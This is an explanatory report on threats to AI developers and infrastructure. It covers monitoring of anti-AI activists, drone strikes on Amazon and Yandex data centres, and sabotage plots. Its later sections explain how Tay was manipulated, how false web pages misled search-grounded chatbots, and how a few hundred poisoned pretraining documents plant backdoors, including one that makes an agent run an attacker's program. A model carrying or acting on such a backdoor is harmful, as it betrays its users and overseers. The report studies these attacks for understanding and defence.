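In March 2025, RANE, a corporate intelligence company, offered the federal energy regulator a report on "rising anti-technology sector sentiment". Boguslaw does not say that the regulator bought it. In a May 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts discussed protests by artists, environmentalists, trade unions and people who had lost their jobs or feared losing them. One analyst added that some anti-technology and environmental groups had a history of going beyond protest to violent extremism.

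Kroll, a large investigations firm, advertises "risk intelligence" for data-centre operators on subjects including activism, labour tensions and public controversy. Operators have business reasons to want this, since a boycott or strike could cost them money. But they might easily treat everything in such a report as a security threat.

Liferaft, the source of The Wall Street Journal's figure of a sevenfold rise in threats, belongs to Securitas, one of the world's largest security companies. In July 2026 it published a report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives, based on a scan of thousands of posts. The scan covered anger at executives, opposition to new data centres and complaints about the resources they use. Liferaft warned of a shift from personal frustration to "coordinated rhetoric", which it said matters because movements organise in this way, though peaceful campaigns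 do so as well as violent ones.

All three firms sell to worried clients, so they have little reason to say that most critics are harmless. The Soufan Center instead compared the threats it found with the whole discussion of data centres and found that they were a small part of it. To get the same comparison, a company that buys monitoring could ask the seller how many posts it read, how many contained a threat, and how many of those named a person or place.

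### What Anthropic does

AI companies have their own security teams, and Anthropic's is the best documented. In September 2026, several outlets reported that the company was building a system to track activists who oppose AI. The claim comes from a single article, published in The American Prospect on 9 September and reposted by its author as *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026). Boguslaw wrote that Anthropic was taking a "pre-crime" approach, in which it tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports suspects to the police before any crime occurs.

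Boguslaw relies on three main pieces of evidence, all of them from the company itself:

- **A podcast recorded in 2025.** Two Anthropic security managers spoke with the head of Samdesk, a company that supplies them with alerts about risks. One described how Samdesk had warned them about an hour ahead that a protest had been moved forward. They took a visiting executive to the hotel by another route and used a service entrance. A manager also spoke of moving towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" work on threats.
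- **A job advertisement.** In August 2026 Anthropic was looking for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track and investigate "global threats". The advertisement listed activism among them, along with terrorism, crime and spying by states.
- **A statement to The Wall Street Journal in July.** Anthropic said that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" in order to notice escalation early.

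Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. The closest thing to a response in Boguslaw's article is the company's statement to the Journal, which it gave before he made his claim.

The company's words that he quotes do not include the phrase "pre-crime", which comes from fiction about police who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. As other outlets repeated the story, they tied the phrase more closely to the company. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* applied it to the advertised job. The next day, Krištopaitytė (2026) put the story's main claim in a headline, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. These reports are not separate evidence for the claim because they all draw on the same article.

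The evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests near its executives, keeps records on people whose behaviour worries it, and wants an analyst to treat activism as a possible threat. It is unclear whether the company keeps records on peaceful campaigners. In the podcast example, the managers wanted to know when and where a protest would take place, which they could learn without compiling a file on anyone. The job advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism itself as a threat, without limiting this to activists who threaten or attack people.

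According to the Journal, several people involved in incidents that Anthropic reported to the police were already on the company's list. This suggests that the list includes at least some of the right people. An outsider would also need to know the list's length to judge how good it is, because a list of 20 names that includes three such people is far more useful than a list of 5,000 with the same three.

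#### The man with the rifle

Anthropic also learns of possible threats from conversations with Claude, its chatbot. The company reported a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. The police did not arrest him, according to Common Dreams.

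This case is much closer to behavioural threat assessment than to the monitoring of activists, although Boguslaw presents it as an example of reporting someone for speech. The man had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so any competent assessor would have wanted to know more.

Anthropic's handling of the report is easier to criticise. Its employee refused to show the police the full messages, citing company policy. That protected the man's privacy, but it left officers unable to check the accusation properly. According to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*, the report came five days after his message, which would have been a long delay if he had been serious.

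Companies may report more such users in future. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted by Common Dreams, said that AI companies come under more pressure to "over-disclose" as they become more hated. A company that doesn't report a user who later kills someone faces lawsuits and public anger, while a mistaken report mainly harms the user.

### The dispute over civil liberties

#### The case for watching early

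The police say assessments like Philadelphia's alert officers to possible dangers and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. Their spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said the center respects people's right to express opinions and protest peacefully. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes within its remit. That statement is about investigations, not about what fusion centers collect.

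There is a strong argument for early warning. The posts are public, and police can read them without stopping anyone from posting. If police ignored open talk of burning down a building and someone then burned it down, the public would rightly ask why. Officials in these disputes also face intimidation. The Soufan Center reports that the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a company was building a disputed data centre, announced her resignation in May 2026 and cited death threats.

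A grievance about data centres can also form part of a far more serious plot. In June the authorities disrupted a plan to kill senior government officials at a martial-arts event at the White House. According to The Soufan Center, anger about data centres' water use was one of several grievances behind the plan. Police who knew nothing about the dispute over water might have missed the meaning of remarks about it.

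#### The case against it

Civil-liberties lawyers reply that police scrutiny does harm before anyone is arrested. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that opposition to data centres consists of "legitimate, popular political concerns". He fears that the police are portraying it as a breeding ground for something sinister, and that their attention will discourage people from speaking. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, says that agencies have long treated protest, and even strong opinions, as precursors to violence. He considers suspicious-activity reports very unreliable because officers can fill vague descriptions of innocent behaviour with their own biases.

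They have good reason to worry. Fusion centers have previously warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because the state had paid a private firm for reports on groups including anti-fracking activists.

A presidential memorandum known as NSPM-7 directs federal agencies to investigate political violence, focusing on groups tied to views such as "anti-capitalism". Someone who attends an anti-capitalist protest against a data centre might fit both that description and the new label for anti-technology extremists.

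Some critics of the monitoring have no sympathy for the protesters' cause. Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls much anti-technology feeling illogical and accepts that some of it could lead to vandalism or violence, but she argues that broad new categories of extremist give the authorities an excuse to monitor peaceful groups. She would rather politicians toned down their own rhetoric against technology companies.

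#### Where the two sides disagree

Gripp's reply does not fully answer Hetznecker's objection. Hetznecker objects mainly to the police listing protest as a sign that crime was becoming more likely, and less to their calling it a crime. An officer can respect the right to protest and still use that list to decide where to send a patrol or whose posts to read.

American law leaves considerable room for this kind of monitoring. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government may punish a call for violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The blog's call to attack, which names no target, would probably be protected. But the ruling does not restrict reading such posts. The First Amendment also restrains only the government, so private companies such as Anthropic or Liferaft may legally watch public posts that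 the police would have to justify watching.

Neither side has published the facts that would make the dispute easier to settle. The most important are whether police keep files of names from protests and posts, and what happens to those names afterwards. A general bulletin about anonymous posts intrudes far less than a permanent record that a particular woman attended a planning meeting. Companies could answer the same question by publishing what puts a person on their lists, how long they keep the record, and when they pass it to the police.

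The public evidence is also biased. Boguslaw, who wrote the Wired article and both Prospect articles, is plainly critical of the monitoring. His quotations may be accurate, but they are a small selection from more than 1,000 pages, and the rest could contain more careful analysis or worse examples.

### False alarms and lost tips

Watching critics in general has drawbacks even if the only goal is to prevent attacks. Attackers are so rare that a wide search produces mostly false alarms, and officers who follow up complaints about electricity bills have less time to investigate a man who has threatened a named councillor.

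Surveillance could also make a few people more dangerous. The Counter Extremism Project cites Veilleux-Lepage's warning that treating lawful opposition as a security problem may strengthen the belief that peaceful protest is pointless. He sees that belief as one of the steps towards violence. A resident who finds a police analyst taking notes at a budget meeting may conclude that the authorities are on the company's side.

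The greatest practical loss may be information from campaigners, who are often best placed to notice when someone in their group begins to change. On PauseAI's forum, for example, one of Daniel Moreno-Gama's messages had been flagged as ambiguous long before police had heard of him. A moderator who expects the police to investigate the whole group may delete a worrying message and ban its author. The police then don't learn about the message, and the author loses contact with the people who knew him.

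It is unclear how often this happens, because nobody records the tips that people withhold. Monitoring can also find some people whom nobody would have reported. But monitoring and tips need not conflict if the police watch for the right things. A fusion center could drop boycotts and complaints about bills from its list, and tell campaign groups that it wants to hear about threats against named people, attempts to obtain explosives, and unusual interest in guards or power supplies. A moderator who saw such a message would then have a clear reason to call, and less reason to fear the consequences for the rest of the group.

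## How much harm does physical damage to a data centre do?

The police analysts in Philadelphia expected extremists to try to disable data centres. Even if they are right, the risk also depends on the consequence of an attack, the third term in RAND's formula. Planners had little evidence about this until 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and Ukrainian drones damaged those of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Both companies have since reported what they lost. No known extremist has resources close to those of these two armies, so the strikes are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack.

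### Why a service can survive the loss of a building

The computers in a data centre, called servers, depend on electricity, cooling, network connections and maintenance staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an analysis by the security specialist Connor Martin, points out that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move. Replacing them is also expensive and slow.

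The service a data centre provides is easier to protect than the building. An email company might keep a copy of every message in each of two cities, far enough apart that one fire or power cut can't affect both. If one building burns down, the other still has the messages, but customers can read them only if it has enough spare servers to take over.

Spare capacity runs out quickly as sites are lost. Suppose a company has three equal sites, each running at 60 per cent of capacity. If it loses one, the other two can do all the work at 90 per cent. If it loses two, the last site can handle only 56 per cent of the work, and the company has to choose which services to switch off. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports a similar limit at Yandex. A source familiar with the company's systems told The Bell, a Russian business outlet, that Yandex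 could cope with losing one data centre but that losing several would endanger its core services.

The precautions sometimes work even in wartime. On the night of 18 October 2026 a drone hit a data centre belonging to VK, a Russian social-media company, and VK reported that its services stayed available as normal, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). VK didn't say in its statement how much of the site the drone damaged, so the attack may not have tested the precautions much.

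#### Accidents and attacks

Large cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, divide each geographic region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres. A customer can run its software in several zones, so that the others take over if one fails.

This works very well against accidents, because an accident in one zone rarely affects the next. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an accident destroys a given zone. The chance that separate accidents destroy all three zones of a region in the same year is:

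0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of war each year, and that in a war the enemy has an even chance of destroying each zone. The chance that war destroys all three is:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 800

In this example, war is less likely than accidents to destroy any single zone, at 0.5 per cent a year compared with 1 per cent. But war is 1,250 times as likely to destroy all three, because the same enemy can attack each of them. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the Gulf outages to the same problem: standard backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at the same time.

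### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American military bases after the United States and Israel attacked it. On 1 March 2026, customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, began to report outages in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. About 60 services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

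CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers* reports that drones directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting.

Many of the people affected had no direct dealings with Amazon. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports disruption at three large banks, one of which lost its mobile app and call centre, and outages at two payment companies. Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app, also went down but was back by 3 March.

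Repairing the region took far longer:

- **3 March:** AWS estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connectivity fully, according to The National (2026).
- **April:** Disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.
- **30 April:** AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and had stopped billing customers there. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports that some of them had been in trouble since early March.
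- **15 September:** AWS announced that it could not restore some of its customers' data at all.

The September announcement covers everything customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones more than six months after the first strike. It promised further news about Bahrain in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand".

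AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone there was damaged in March, and most had moved before the region failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They had several weeks to copy their data. Customers of a site that burned down overnight would not, so the Gulf record may understate the harm from sudden damage. It is also unclear how much data AWS lost, because the published parts of its updates include no figure.

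The damage was small for Amazon as a whole. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales grew by 39.3 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years, to an annual rate of $184 billion. But a customer whose only records were in Bahrain may have lost them permanently.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukraine attacked Yandex after Russia had spent a month striking Ukrainian data centres and telecoms equipment. Drones hit a site in Sasovo on 8 October, one in Kaluga on 9 October and one in Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex had five or six data centres in Russia, depending on the source, so the strikes damaged at least half of them within four days.

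The third strike disrupted more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. These included Yandex's voice assistant and the interfaces other companies use to access its AI models. Banking apps and supermarket chains also had problems. The pizza chain Dodo couldn't take orders online or in its shops, UA.News reports, and outages spread to Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia. Yandex's taxi drivers took jobs by phone and got addresses by text message.

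The attack on Vladimir also cut electricity in parts of the city. By that morning crews had restored heating, water and about 80 per cent of the power, according to the regional governor. The fires may have done other harm that nobody has measured. CEOBS, a research group that studies the environmental effects of war, warns in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) that data centres are often in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution from such attacks.

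#### Three weeks for services, months for equipment

Yandex's best-known services returned first. On the day of the third strike, the company said it was restoring access to search, maps, taxis and email, although some functions were missing and customers still could not reach their money in Yandex Pay, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). By 30 October, every service was running again with its key functions, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026), a Russian technology report. Engineers had also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which Yandex says normally takes months.

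Replacing the damaged equipment will take much longer. Experts consulted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated about six months, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

#### Who lost data

Yandex Disk, which stores people's photographs and documents, kept copies of each file at different sites, so a file remained available as long as one copy was accessible. Engineers spent weeks reassembling racks of drives and piecing together damaged files. By 30 November Yandex had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

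Yandex Cloud made customers responsible for their own backups. Those who used its backup tools lost nothing, Yandex says, but it could not restore 2.84 per cent of all customer data because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes.

All these figures come from Yandex, which has an interest in suggesting that customers could have prevented the losses. The percentage is also an average, so it doesn't show how many customers lost data, and a small firm that kept everything on one destroyed server may have lost it all. Still, the difference between Disk and Cloud is what one would expect if the survival of data depended mainly on having another copy.

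Customers may also have to bear the cost. After the strikes, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that exempts it from liability for drone attacks, although the company said many of its services already had similar terms. An AI developer that rents servers from a cloud company likewise can't assume that the company has backed up its data or will pay for any losses.

Laws can limit where companies store backups. According to Mint, Ukrainian providers have backed up information on servers in the European Union, while Russian companies have fewer options because of strict rules on keeping data inside the country. A backup in another Russian city may still be within range of the same drones.

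### Training runs and scarce chips

A finished AI model's weights are a file, so backup copies protect the model well. A developer that stores the weights in two places can lose either building and keep the model, though it also has to guard each extra copy against theft.

Copies protect a model much less while it is still in training. To train a large model, developers usually connect thousands of specialised chips in one cluster. The chips exchange results continuously, so training stops if the building that houses them fails. Mint notes that small, scattered sites cannot replace such clusters.

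Developers limit the loss by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained weights from which they can resume. Imagine a 90-day training run that loses its building at the end of day 60, when the latest checkpoint stored elsewhere is a day old. The developer has lost one day's work and has 31 days of training left. How late it finishes depends on what other chips it has:

| Replacement | Time needed after the attack | Delay |
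|---|---|---|
| An equal cluster, free at once | 31 days | 1 day |
| A cluster half as fast, free at once | 62 days | 32 days |
| An equal cluster, after a 180-day wait for chips | 211 days | 181 days |

The checkpoint is the same in all three cases, so the delay depends almost entirely on how soon the developer can get chips. If the second cluster is busy with other work, such as answering users' questions, the developer has to delay one job or the other.

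Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses largely to train AI models, were in two of the damaged data centres. They run on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. A few days after the strikes, Martin expected them to set Russian AI back further. But according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026), Yandex later said that the drones had not damaged the supercomputers and that it was installing them at new sites, though it gave no date for restarting them.

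If Yandex is right, its AI work was interrupted but it did not lose its main training machines. Other damage may still slow its training, because some of the servers that answer users' requests by day are used for training at night. The supercomputers date from 2021 and now rank between 101st and 161st in the world, so what happened to them is weak evidence of how much losing a modern cluster would harm a leading developer.

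### Attacks by people without a state

#### The plot in Virginia

Seth Aaron Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls, Texas, is the clearest case of an individual who set out to destroy a data centre. In early 2021 he discussed blowing up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. According to plea documents described in IMPO's *Man Pleads Guilty to Planned Amazon Attack*, he told a confidential source that he hoped the attack would "kill off 70%" of the internet. Fox Business' *Amazon data center targeted in Texas man's foiled bomb plot, FBI says* reports that he believed the servers there provided services to the FBI and the CIA.

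A member of the public reported alarming posts by a Texas man who was plotting to attack data centres. FBI agents arrested him in April when he tried to get an explosive device from a man he thought was a supplier, but who worked for the FBI. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to 10 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

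The exact effect of a successful bombing is unknown, but Pendley's figure of 70 per cent of the internet was far too high, because a single building holds only a small part of it. When Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf, the outages were serious but largely regional. Disruption from an attack in Virginia could have spread further, because Amazon probably runs more services from there. A bomb could also have killed people working in the building.

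#### The Berlin power cuts

In September 2025 arsonists cut off electricity to about 50,000 homes and businesses in south-east Berlin, some for more than two days. People claiming responsibility said in an anonymous statement that their target was the Adlershof technology park, whose companies they accused of serving the arms and security industries. They named several fields, including AI.

A second fire, on 3 January 2026, left about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses in the south-west of the city without electricity in freezing weather. The grid operator finished restoring power on 7 January. A group calling itself the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a name far-left saboteurs have used for years, claimed the attack and complained about the energy that AI and data centres use.

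Residents suffered most of the harm. In both cases the link to AI comes from statements by people who claimed the attacks, and AI was only one of their grievances. There is no good evidence that either attack seriously interrupted an AI service.

#### Burning phone masts in Britain

A false rumour linking 5G to Covid-19 apparently prompted many of the fires that damaged dozens of mobile-phone masts in Britain in the spring of 2020. Some of the masts did not carry 5G, and one served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham.

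The fires did not bring down the national phone network, which has thousands of masts, many with overlapping coverage. But a local failure could matter a great deal to patients trying to phone their families. A campaign of small attacks can therefore hurt some people badly while doing little damage to the technology it is meant to stop.

### What the difference in scale rests on

| Attack or plot | Attacker | Disruption | Recovery | Known permanent data loss |
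|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the Gulf, from March 2026 | Iran | About 60 services at first | Incomplete after six months | Data held only in Bahrain or one UAE zone |
| Yandex, October 2026 | Ukraine | More than 80 services | Key functions back in about three weeks | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Unidentified, anonymous claim | Power to about 50,000 homes and businesses | More than two days | None |
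| Berlin, January 2026 | Claimed by Vulkangruppe | Power to about 45,000 households | About four days | None |
| British phone masts, 2020 | Various arsonists | Local phone coverage | Varied | None |
| Amazon in Virginia, 2021 | Lone plotter | None | Not needed | None |

The state attacks stand out from the Berlin sabotage because they did lasting damage to the machines that store data, and because they continued. The number of people affected does not explain the difference, since the Berlin sabotage also affected a great many. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four days, and AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain while it was still dealing with the damage to the first. Repair is slow and dangerous when another attack may come at any time.

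States can also fail and try again. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Vladimir strike. The ministry may have exaggerated, and most of the drones probably had other targets, but Ukraine could evidently lose many drones in one night and still reach the data centre. A lone attacker may never get a second attempt. Pendley went to prison before he could carry out his first attack, and in Berlin repair crews could start work without expecting another attack the next day.

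This advantage has limits. A state can hire local people to carry out an attack, and Lithuanian officials suspect that Russia did so in October 2026, when someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius. CEOBS thinks the target was more likely equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

The harm also depends on whether the victim has other sites. Amazon has many regions, and Yandex had other data centres to fall back on. A small AI company that keeps all its training data, checkpoints and chips in one building could lose as much from a fire as the worst-hit AWS customers lost in a war. Developers can do little about an army's drones, but they can avoid keeping everything in one building.

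### Could states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the vulnerability of data centres could be useful, because the threat of sabotage could stop any one country from seizing control of the most powerful AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

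Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with vastly superior AI could dominate or even destroy its rivals, and that the rivals, knowing this, would not wait for it to happen. They could disrupt the project with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike its data centres. A state that expected this response would have little to gain from racing ahead. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged the nuclear powers from attacking each other. They also propose ways to make it more stable, such as building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

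The main objection to this proposal is that states may not be able to tell when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates after it. Under this proposal, a state would have to strike before its rival succeeded, relying on uncertain intelligence about a secret project's progress. It might strike too early and start a war over a project that was never a threat, or wait until the rival already had the system it feared. Governments that disagree about how close AI is to such power would also disagree about when to strike.

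A strike might not set the project back far enough either. An attacker can destroy a cluster, but if the developer has a copy of the weights elsewhere, it could continue once it found other chips. In the invented training run, the same attack causes a delay of one day or six months, and a foreign government would struggle to predict which. Defenders of the proposal can reply that even a few months' delay might matter in a close race, and that a state can strike again.

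The events of 2026 are only a weak test, because neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to stop a project to build a dominant AI, but they do give some reason for doubt. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres even though Ukraine could retaliate, and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described his country's response as "mirror-like". The two countries were already at war, so neither risked starting one by attacking. Governments at peace would have more reason to hold back, but also more reason to doubt that a rival would bomb a data centre over a training run.

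## What can hostile people do to a model without entering the building?

Hostile people can make a model misbehave without damaging its data centre. They can mislead it as users, plant false material where its developer will collect it, or misuse a job at the company.

### Hostile users and the failure of Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter and two messaging apps. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day its tweets included praise for Hitler and a wish that feminists would die. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". According to a press report in the database, some of these people came from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan.

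Microsoft's chatbot Tay had two weaknesses. It was a single program that learned new language from everyone who talked to it, so a phrase one group taught it could appear in its replies to strangers. It would also repeat whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". This required no learning, because the user wrote the abuse and Tay published it under Microsoft's name. It is unclear how many of the offensive tweets came from each weakness. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse, and it already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China.

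Developers of today's leading chatbots generally keep the weights fixed while people chat, so a user who coaxes abuse out of a chatbot normally affects only that conversation. A company may later train a new version on some conversations and ratings, but its staff can filter them first. A group that wanted to repeat the attack on Tay would have to get past the filter, then wait for the next version to find out whether it had worked.

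#### False pages and live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which exposes them to some of the same manipulation as Tay. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. They probably found the page by searching, despite Schneier's title, because a day is almost certainly too short for them to have been trained on it.

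A group did something similar in June 2026. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai had spent months posting absurd claims, such as that blue whales are orange, hoping AI systems would repeat them. According to Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026), the search engine DuckDuckGo then showed users AI answers stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice-president. The answers cited a fake local news site and a genuine ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies. Brave, another search engine, gave similar answers.

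The Russian-language broadcaster RTVI describes the forum as satirical and reports that it has about 45,000 members. DuckDuckGo admitted that the forum's members had fooled it and promised improvements. It could correct the answers quickly because the false claim was on web pages and not in a model's weights. This joke was easy to recognise, but a false story that a councillor had taken a bribe from a data-centre company would be more believable, and more dangerous in a town where people were already sending threats.

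### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

To change a model itself, an outsider has to get material into its training data. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. They then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, in a stage called post-training. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data may try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

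*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

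#### The experiment

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in total.

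They then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, to detect gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training text was not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the training text, as was previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

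#### What it did not show

The backdoor did very little harm, because it made the model produce nonsense only when a user typed the trigger. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior.

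The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. An outsider could easily write 250 documents, but would have to publish them and hope that a developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, picked them up. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data the main obstacle for attackers, and that was true before anyone knew how few documents were necessary.

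### What the follow-up studies of 2026 add

Two later teams investigated the steps that Souly and colleagues had left out.

#### Getting into the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would end up in training data. They simulated the process on archived pages, so they didn't post anything on real sites. Three things have to happen:

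- The page must have a comment section (3.4 per cent of pages did).
- The comment must survive when software extracts the page's text (71.9 per cent).
- The page must pass the developer's filters (5.5 per cent).

Probability of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = about 0.13 per cent

An attacker would therefore have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Nobody could do that by hand, but Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do it with automated commenting. A real campaign might be less successful than the simulation because moderators delete spam.

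They also trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models came to favour the same company, but post-training removed much of this bias. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

#### Surviving post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a more worrying result with a more dangerous behaviour. They built AI agents that carry out commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program. The backdoor survived post-training on clean data. With one kind of trigger, the success rate rose with size:

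| Parameters | Test requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

With the other kind, the 4-billion model reached only 10.5 per cent.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once. An agent that ran the command in only 8 per cent of attempts could reach 92.7 per cent on this measure. An 8 per cent rate would still be serious, because a widely used agent makes far more than 32 attempts.

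Hu and colleagues' headline result also required poison amounting to 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier study's 420,000, the largest model's success rate fell but stayed above zero.

The two teams seem to disagree about whether size protects a model. This may be because a preference for Boeing affects ordinary answers, so post-training can correct it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so post-training has nothing to correct. Neither team tested a model near the size of the leading ones, so a developer can't assume that its post-training would remove a backdoor, or that 250 documents would be enough to plant one.

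### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, to protest against AI or to protect their work.

#### Artists' tools

Artists can use a program called Glaze to alter their images slightly so that image generators have trouble imitating their style. Another program, Nightshade, is meant to damage models that train on the altered images. A generator might, for example, learn to draw the wrong thing when someone asks for a mermaid. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release, and that in tests fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response to a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

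*Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, presents it as a way to make companies respect artists who refuse to let them use their work. If a company filters out every Nightshade image to protect its model, the artist still gets what she wanted, because the company no longer trains on her pictures. An artist who alters her own pictures for this purpose is defending her property more than attacking anyone else's.

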